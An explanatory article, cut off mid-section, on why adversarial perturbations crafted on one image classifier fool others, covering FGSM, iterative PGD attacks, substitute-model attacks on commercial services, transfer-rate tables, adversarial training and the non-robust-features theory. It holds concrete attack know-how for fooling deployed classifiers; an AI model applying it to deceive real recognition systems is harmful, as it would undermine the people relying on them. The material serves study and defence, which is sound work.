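# Transferability of Adversarial Examples Between Image Classifiers

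## How an image attack is made on one classifier and used on another

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "ostrich" or "washer". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do this through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. They also tested images altered to fool one network on other networks with different layers or different training data. In their first tests, on handwritten digits, between 2% and 87% of the images fooled the second network too, depending on the pair.

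Researchers call this effect transfer. It lets an attacker prepare an image on their own network (the surrogate) and then use it against a system whose workings are secret (the victim). It is also puzzling, because two networks that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255 if the file stores 8 bits per value. The network turns the list into one score per category, and a final operation called the softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The label is the category with the largest probability.

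Training needs a number for how wrong an output is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right category:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image and y is its correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it assigns a probability of 0.1.

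The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers increases. During training, the computer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values instead, using the gradient with respect to those values to make the loss rise. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can compute either gradient.

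### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limit could paint over the picture, so studies fix a perturbation budget, written ε. For images, this is usually the most that any single colour value may change. Papers write the budget as a fraction because software often rescales the 0–255 range to run from 0 to 1. Under a budget of 4/255 (1.6% of the full range), a stored value of 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124; under 16/255 (6.3%), it may end anywhere from 104 to 136. Some papers omit the denominator. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), for example, writes 8/255 as ε = 8. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to 16/255 or less, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise if they notice them at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang,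 Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, also uses 16/255 as its common setting.

Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every move pushes the score the same way. The total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.001 and an ε of 4/255, the score moves by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds of a category more than tenfold. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.006 if the weights were equal in size, because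 its effects mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough near a given image for the same arithmetic to apply.

The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. This kind of attack, called a minimum-distortion attack, stops close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label switches. An attack with a fixed budget keeps increasing the loss as far as the budget allows, and may end well past that boundary.

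### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The symbol ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the right label, and backpropagates to get one gradient entry per colour value. The attacker then adds ε to each value whose entry is positive and subtracts ε from each value whose entry is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, it would be highest with each value at one end of its allowed range, and the sign of the entry would determine which end. For logistic regression, a two-category classifier based on a weighted sum, the method gives the worst possible perturbation exactly. For a deep network,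 it is an approximation that gets worse as the image moves further from the original.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a smaller stride, recomputing the gradient each time. Their version, now usually called I-FGSM (I for iterative), is

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. The clip operation puts back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image, or outside the range 0 to 255. Consider a single colour value that starts at 120, under a budget of 4 and with a step of 2. The gradient entries are invented for the illustration.

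| Step | Gradient entry | Value before | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | 120 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | +0.01 | 122 | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | +0.02 | 124 | 126 | 124 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 124 | 122 | 122 |

FGSM would have read the first entry, +0.03, and gone straight to 124. The repeated attack also reaches 124, and the clip holds it there at step 3. By step 4 the other pixels have moved too, the loss now rises when this value falls, and the attack backs off to 122. (A value that started at 253 would have stopped at 255, the top of the range, and not at 257.)

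Such corrections make the attack succeed much more often against the network that supplies the gradients. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with its own gradients, FGSM made it mislabel 49.2% of the images and I-FGSM 99.6%. They used ten steps of 1.6/255 each, and 300 steps for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

Nearly the same procedure is also called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that repeated FGSM is essentially PGD applied to the negative of the loss. Their version starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. But the name is used loosely, and the attack that Awad and colleagues call PGD starts from the clean image, so it is effectively I-FGSM.

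### What the attacker knows

Everything so far requires the gradient of some network, and attacks differ in whose gradient it is.

| Setting | What the attacker has | Feedback from the victim during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim's design, weights and gradients | Its exact loss and gradient |
| Query, with scores | The ability to send images | Some or all of its category scores |
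| Query, labels only | The ability to send images | The winning label |
| Transfer | A surrogate's design, weights and gradients | None |

A white-box attack is the worst case for the defender. The main reason to study it is to test against that case, according to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. In a query attack, the attacker cannot compute the gradient and relies on the victim's outputs instead. If the victim returns scores, the attacker changes the image slightly in some direction, measures how much the right label's score changes, and estimates the slope from the difference. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that the victim already mislabels and work back towards the original along the decision boundary. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

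Both query and transfer attacks are called "black-box", which causes confusion. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that papers used the term for very different amounts of access and asked authors to state exactly what they allowed. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker may send queries, how much the victim returns (a label, the top few scores or all of them), and how much data the attacker holds and how closely it resembles the victim's training data. They also noted whether the attacker can download a ready-trained surrogate. Some attacks are hybrids that start from a surrogate's perturbation and then refine it with queries, so their success rates don't show how well a pure transfer attack would do.

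In a pure transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate classifier S to attack a victim classifier V. The attacker looks for the image x′ within the budget that maximizes the surrogate's loss, L_S(x′, y), without using the victim's loss, L_V. The attack works if V mislabels x′.

At step 1 in the table, the surrogate's gradient entry for the colour value was +0.03, so the attack raised the value by 2. If the victim's entry for the same value is −0.02, this change lowers the victim's loss by about 0.04 and makes the attack on the victim slightly weaker. A white-box attacker would never have made this change, and a query attacker could discover the mistake, but a transfer attacker cannot detect it and relies on the surrogate's gradient again at the next step. The perturbation raises the victim's loss only if the entries where the two networks' gradients agree in sign outweigh those where they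 disagree. The attacker also cannot tell when to stop, because the surrogate's loss can keep rising while the victim's stays the same. The attacker must also choose which of several finished images to send without information from the victim, and Suya and colleagues called for better ways to make that choice.

### What makes a surrogate independent

Transfer is surprising only to the extent that the two networks are unrelated, so it matters what "independently trained" means. In the weakest sense, the networks have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. Mądry and colleagues used such an "independently initialized and trained copy" as one source of transferred attacks, and a network with a different architecture, or arrangement of layers, as another. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier changed the data as well. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST,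 a collection of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves and trained networks on each. Some adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half still fooled networks trained on the other. The two halves did, however, share the same ten categories and the same style of picture.

Independence is therefore a matter of degree. Many networks in use today are less independent than their names suggest, because their makers start from the same public weights or train on the same public images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs among 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that separate genuine from synthetic or manipulated media. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone (the main body of the network), and between detectors that shared training or pretraining data. Which kind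 of sharing mattered most depended on the attack.

At the far end from independence is a surrogate that the attacker builds out of the victim's own answers, usually called a substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, designed the best-known method. The attacker collects a few images, perhaps ten of each digit, sends them to the victim and records the labels that come back. They train a substitute on these pairs. From each image they then make a new one, shifted in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and ask the victim to label the new images as well. Each round doubles the training set and brings the substitute's decision boundary closer to the victim's. (NIST describes these queries as score-based, but the attacker in the paper sees only labels.)

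In the last stage, the attacker computes the perturbations on the substitute alone, as in a transfer attack, but the substitute is an approximate copy of the victim classifier. A commercial classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the images made this way, which showed that an outsider can copy a classifier well enough to attack it. This result is much weaker evidence that unrelated networks share weaknesses. According to Goodfellow, an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", whereas one who copies the victim can raise the success rate with more effort.

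### Counting success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains nothing from being mistaken for just anyone and has to pass for a person with access. To aim at a chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss for t in place of the right label and steps downhill:

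xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, t)))

(The subscript t counts steps; the t inside the loss is the chosen label.) Kurakin and colleagues targeted the category that the network rated least likely. They wanted to avoid trivial successes on ImageNet, a photo collection with so many similar categories that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. A target makes the test of transfer much stricter, because the victim must give the same wrong label as the surrogate, not just any wrong label.

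The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define for untargeted attacks as

success rate = (number of attacked images with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of attacked images)

where f is the victim's label. If the victim mislabels 300 of 1,000 attacked images, the rate is 30%. A targeted rate counts only the images with f(x′) = t. The denominator includes failures, and for that reason researchers commonly call every image that an attack produces an adversarial example, whether or not it fools anything. Some papers report the victim's accuracy on the attacked images instead, so that a low number means a strong attack. The plain formula also credits the attack with images that the victim would have got wrong anyway, unless the experimenters first discard them, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which attacked only images that every system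 involved had handled correctly.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train a network on attacks against itself. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight in training to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. On MNIST, the network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that most later work uses:

choose weights θ to minimise the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

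The inner maximization represents the attacker, who perturbs the images to raise the loss, and the trainer adjusts the weights in the outer minimization to lower it. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

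Researchers call a network trained this way a robust model, and one trained ordinarily a standard model. Robust models resist attacks only partly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a standard network. Under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the robust network's accuracy was 45.8%.

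## How often attacks transfer between ordinary image classifiers

Transfer rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the two networks, the size of the perturbation and whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label. The earliest measurements showed much of this range.

### Early experiments

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on one half of the MNIST digits and altered the test images just enough to make it mislabel every one. A second network of the same design, trained on the other half, mislabelled 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.1% of the clean images and 2.4% of images with random noise of the same size. The attack itself therefore accounts for less than 4 percentage points. The rate was low partly because a minimum-distortion attack fails on any network whose decision boundary lies slightly further out than the first network's. When they enlarged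 the perturbations without recomputing them, from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the larger size caused only 2.7% errors. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size alone, even though the two networks shared no training images.

Clean errors also inflate some of the other early figures. One linear model in the study, trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights, mislabelled 22.7% of the images made to attack another linear model. But it also mislabelled 21.2% of its unaltered training images, so the attack hardly transferred.

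Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether transfer is peculiar to neural networks. They compared them with four other kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression
- support vector machines, which place the boundary between categories as far as possible from the training examples
- decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

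Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier, training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds, which were support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Attacks also transferred between different kinds. A support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% of the images made for a logistic regression model, and a decision tree mislabelled 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant, mislabelling between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images depending on which kind of model they were made for.

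So transfer does not require depth, and in this experiment the simplest models had the most mistakes in common. However, FGSM could change each brightness value by 25% or 30% of its range, far more than the 16/255 (about 6%) common for photographs. The attack on decision trees has no setting for the size of the change and made much smaller changes than the others, so the results are not a fair comparison of the five kinds of model as surrogates.

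The same study reported error rates of 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. Like the MetaMind result, these figures are weak evidence of how often attacks transfer between unrelated models, because the researchers trained each substitute on labels returned by the victim (800 in this study). They had also uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon's service, and found that it used logistic regression, which had the highest transfer rates in their tests.

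Attacks built on a substitute do not always transfer well, even when the substitute was trained on the victim's outputs. In earlier work, Papernot and colleagues attacked a local classifier of traffic signs. Their perturbations fooled the substitutes at least 98.98% of the time and the victim between 64.24% and 69.03% of the time. When they tried nine substitute designs against one digit classifier, the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best substitute had the same design as the victim. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The spread of 32 points is substantial for an attacker who has to guess the victim's design, although the researchers called the effect of design limited.

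Digits are small, simple images, and it was not obvious that these results would hold for photographs in a thousand categories. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this on ImageNet with five public networks. They chose 100 images that all five labelled correctly, ran a 100-step attack on each network, and tested the altered images on the other four. Every attack fooled its own network on all 100 images, and between 61% and 95% of the images also fooled another network, depending on the pair. Random noise fooled the networks much less often.

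These high rates needed large perturbations. The typical change to a colour value (the root mean square) was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, whereas under a budget of 16/255 it cannot exceed 16. When the researchers kept the typical change below 2, the attacks still fooled the network they were designed to fool but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service. They did not know its training data or design, and they did not build a substitute model from its answers. Most of the untargeted images fooled it. Clarifai's labels did not correspond to ImageNet's, so the researchers judged by eye whether a returned label was wrong, which makes the result less exact than the others. The result is still better evidence of transfer between independent systems than the higher rates against Amazon and Google.

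### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark measures transfer under uniform conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Unless they note otherwise, they compute each perturbation on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. They test the perturbations on seven ordinarily trained models (three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and on five defended systems. A convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods of the image, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, using weights that depend on the patches' content.

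The two simplest attacks give the baseline. The table shows the percentage of images that each network mislabelled.

| Network | Type | One-step FGSM | Ten-step I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Convolutional | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| Swin | Transformer | 19.4 | 15.7 |
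| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9 | 7.5 |

An attack that almost always succeeds on the surrogate fools VGG-16 about one time in three and ViT about one time in thirteen (7.5%). Even the ViT figure may include images that ViT would have misclassified without an attack.

Attacks built for transfer, such as OPS, can succeed more often than these plain attacks. OPS is the strongest method in the benchmark and fools ViT 90.6% of the time from the same surrogate.

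### Why the one-step attack transfers better

The repeated attack succeeds twice as often as FGSM on ResNet-50 but less often on the other seven networks. FGSM's lead is largest on VGG-16, at 18 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance in the sample of 1,000 images. FGSM also fools VGG-16 more often than it fools the surrogate, but only by about 5 points, and this is weaker evidence because VGG-16 may be easier to fool.

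The reversal shows that success on the surrogate poorly predicts success on other networks. After the first step, I-FGSM keeps adjusting the perturbation to fool ResNet-50, and those adjustments do not help against the other networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in transfer to overfitting, in which the perturbation becomes dependent on details of the surrogate that the other networks lack.

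Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. FGSM moves nearly every colour value by the full 16, while the steps of I-FGSM can partly cancel, so its perturbation is usually smaller overall. An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. They compared their 100-step attack with a single step along the gradient and gave both roughly the same root-mean-square size. The single step failed on 1% to 5% of the images on its own network, where the long attack never failed. On the other networks it succeeded about 82% of the time on average, against about 80% for the long attack. With size held equal, then, the one-step attack had almost no advantage, but the extra 99 steps had not improved transfer either. (The average hides one large difference: with GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the single step did clearly better on all three ResNets.)

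Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also found, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, that multi-step attacks on ImageNet classifiers transferred somewhat less than single-step ones. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model, but attacks designed for transfer have since made that advice outdated.

The size of the reversal also depends on how researchers measure transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the "fooling rate" as the share of images that fool the victim among those that fool the surrogate. Counting only those images makes almost no difference for I-FGSM, because 996 of the 1,000 images fool the surrogate, ResNet-50. It matters much more for FGSM, because at least 54 of the 546 images that VGG-16 mislabels did not fool ResNet-50. The survey's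 definition excludes these images, although an attacker who only wants the victim to fail would count them as successes.

### Which networks share mistakes

In the benchmark, I-FGSM fools the three other convolutional networks 29% of the time on average and the four transformers 12% of the time. Inception-v3, the hardest of these convolutional networks to fool (17.7%), is close to Swin, the easiest transformer (15.7%). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also found that attacks from convolutional surrogates transferred more to other convolutional networks and least to transformers, and that Inception-v3 was less vulnerable than the other convolutional networks. Transfer between transformers was extremely high when they cut the image into patches of the same size, and it fell as the networks grew larger.

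Attacks on medical image classifiers can also transfer at high rates within a model family. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

However, attacks do not necessarily transfer well between models that share a family name. The following table shows the percentage of the 100 images that each victim mislabelled in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They reported the percentage still labelled correctly, which is subtracted from 100 here.

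| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |

The three ResNets differ mainly in their number of layers, yet adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 as often as those made on either of the larger ResNets. With 100 images, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the results would have shown it if attacks transferred much better within a model family.

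The table also shows the influence of perturbation size. Adversarial images made using ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 79% of the time in the table and 36.5% in the 2026 benchmark. The attacks and trained weights also differed, so perturbation size may not explain the whole gap. A transfer rate for a pair of networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

### Transfer is not symmetric

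Images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. GoogLeNet was the worst surrogate of the five, with an average rate of about 68%, and the easiest victim, with an average rate of about 89%.

Transfer rates already differed by direction in the first experiments on digits, by Szegedy and colleagues. Images made on one linear classifier fooled another 87.1% of the time, while the reverse rate was 11.7%. Perturbation size explains part of this difference, since the images that transferred well had been changed by 0.1 on average and the others by 0.062. But two small networks trained on the same half of MNIST had rates of 26.2% in one direction and 6.25% in the other, even though the perturbations were almost equal in size.

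Similarity between two networks cannot by itself explain why attacks transfer more often in one direction than the other, because it is the same whichever network the attacker holds. Transfer rates must also depend on properties of the individual networks, such as how easily the victim changes its label or how far the surrogate's gradient reflects patterns that other networks use.

Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is the most studied case. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) used FGSM and found low transfer from convolutional networks to transformers and higher transfer from transformers to other networks. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack tested transferred much better from the transformer ViT-B/16 to the convolutional network Inception-v3 than in the other direction. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting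 Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that the gap remained when several surrogates were combined. Perturbations computed only on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers, while those computed only on transformers still transferred well to convolutional networks.

Other studies disagree about transformers as surrogates. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* reports generally low transfer from vision transformers to convolutional networks and attributes this to their different building blocks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which transformers were worse surrogates than convolutional networks. It suggests that the usual way of training transformers may be the cause, but also mentions an alternative explanation, that existing attacks were too weak to exploit a transformer fully.

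The benchmark of Wang and colleagues offers some support for that rival explanation. Images made on ViT with PNAPA, an attack that leaves out the part of the gradient passing through a transformer's attention step, fool ResNet-50 47.3% of the time. Images made on ResNet-50 with SGM, which gives more weight to one part of a ResNet's gradient, fool ViT 18.9% of the time. The comparison is loose because the attacks differ. The studies together establish that plain attacks on convolutional networks seldom fool transformers. How often attacks on transformers fool convolutional networks depends on the attack and probably on how the transformer was trained.

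### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label for each of 100 images, far in meaning from the correct one. Their long attack made the network it was crafted on give that label every time, but other networks gave it for only 0 to 4 of the images. Larger perturbations did not raise this number. Even when the researchers counted an attack as successful if the target was among the victim's five most probable labels, the success rate never exceeded 10%.

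The targeted attacks often caused a mistake, but rarely the intended one. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16, and a label close to the intended one for only 2%.

The 2026 benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it tests several attacks in both targeted and untargeted forms. The five attacks in the table randomly alter the image or the network while computing the surrogate's gradient, which makes the perturbation less dependent on one exact input or set of weights. All five use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and their targeted forms succeed against it 84.4% to 100% of the time.

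| Attack | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2 | 14.9 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 7.2 |
| BSR | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 19.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |

The untargeted versions of the first four attacks fool VGG-16 at least 90% of the time. The targeted versions run for thirty times as many steps but produce the chosen label at most 27.2% of the time. L2T, which learns which combination of image alterations to apply at each step, produces the chosen label on VGG-16 80.5% of the time, so attacks using one surrogate can far exceed the 0% to 4% reported in 2016.

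Again, success on the surrogate does not reliably predict transfer. The SU attack produces the chosen label every time on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16. The Logit attack, which directly raises the target category's score before the softmax, succeeds on 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 and 22.8% on VGG-16.

Transformers are mostly harder targets here too. The Logit attack produces the chosen label 2.4% of the time on ViT and 24.7% on Visformer, the latter slightly higher than its rate on VGG-16. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reported lower average rates for the same attack, from 0.6% to 2.8% across ViT, PiT and Visformer. It also found Visformer much easier to fool than the other two and left the reason open.

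Even a low targeted success rate can be significant. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a victim that made random mistakes would almost never choose the attacker's label. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to their images, none of the five networks ever gave the target label. A rate of 3% or 4% therefore means that the same specific features occasionally make an image look like a particular wrong category to both networks.

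### The facts to be explained

An adequate account of transfer between ordinary image classifiers has to explain six findings:

- Perturbations fool networks trained on separate data far more often than random noise of the same size does.
- Transfer rises steeply with the size of the perturbation, and images that barely fool the surrogate seldom fool anything else.
- Extra steps on the surrogate can bring its error rate close to 100% without improving transfer, and often reduce it.
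- Plain attacks on convolutional networks transfer better to other convolutional networks than to most transformers, yet two networks from the same family do not always share more mistakes than two from different families.
- The rate from one network to another can differ greatly from the rate in the reverse direction.
- A chosen wrong label transfers much less often than an arbitrary mistake, but more often than chance would allow, and some attacks raise the rate considerably.

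## The view that classifiers share fragile features of the data

One influential explanation of transfer is that different networks learn the same faint patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns to use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person can see it. A barely visible texture that predicts "cat" as well as a tail or a pair of ears is just as useful for classification. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can replace them with the patterns of another category. Two networks trained on the same kind of images tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that fools one network by changing them will often fool the other too.

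Much of the earlier work treated adversarial examples as defects of the classifier, caused for instance by overfitting to a limited set of training images. Accidental defects should differ between networks, but patterns that belong to the data should recur in every sample.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two categories, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They shift and rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over images and their labels, they call a feature useful if

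E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that f tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to indicate the right category after the worst change δ that the budget allows for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is below zero, so that an attacker can make the feature indicate the wrong category.

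An invented example shows how a sound classifier can come to depend on a fragile feature. Each image consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Within each category, the measurements vary independently and each follows a bell curve. The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.2.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the two categories | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a category | 1 | 0.05 |
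| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this measurement | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)], after rescaling | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The first measurement is a robust feature, and the second is a non-robust one that predicts the label better. The most accurate classifier for these data labels each image by the sign of x₁ + 40x₂. It gives x₂ the larger weight because x₂ varies so little within a category. A typical image of the first category, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, scores 1 + 4 = 5. If the attacker lowers both measurements by 0.2, the score becomes 0.8 − 4 = −3.2 and the label switches. A second classifier trained on a fresh sample of the same data will have nearly the same weights, so the same change will fool it too.

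Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case and prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the distances that matter for telling the categories apart. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for another simplified kind of data, that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature even when a robust one is present. Neither proof covers photographs, whose distribution nobody can write down.

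The definitions extend to more than two categories. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature for one category as non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different category instead.

### The relabelling experiment

Researchers cannot list the features that a deep network uses and test them one by one. Ilyas and colleagues instead built a training set in which, as far as they could arrange it, only non-robust features would help. They proceeded as follows:

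1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target category for each training image.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image until the network gave it the target label.
4. They stored the perturbed image with the target as its label, so that a picture that still looked like a cat might now carry the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pairs alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

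The budget in step 3 limited the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, any category could be the target, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its new label. In the fixed version, the target was always the next category in the list, so every image of a cat was labelled "deer". The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would mislabel the test images. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad kinds of animal. The table shows the percentage of clean test images that the new networks labelled correctly.

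| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories. The networks also scored 44% with fixed targets and 55% with random targets on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, so the results do not depend on quirks of the original test images.

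The fixed version is the stricter test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would label clean images of cats "deer" and get almost every image wrong. The new network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the clean images and the correct label to 43.7%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes. As a control, the researchers computed the perturbations on a robust network, whose labels seldom change under perturbations of this size. A network trained on those images gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the clean images and the shifted label to 65.5%.

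To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with ResNet-50. They compared each architecture's accuracy on clean images with how often attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The attacks, including targeted ones, more often fooled the architectures that reached higher accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that the features that explain the relabelling result also explain transfer. But the experiment covered only five architectures and one surrogate, and an architecture's general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both its accuracy and the rate at which the attacks fool it.

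### Other ways the new network could have learned

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses in August 2019, two of which proposed other reasons for the new networks' accuracy.

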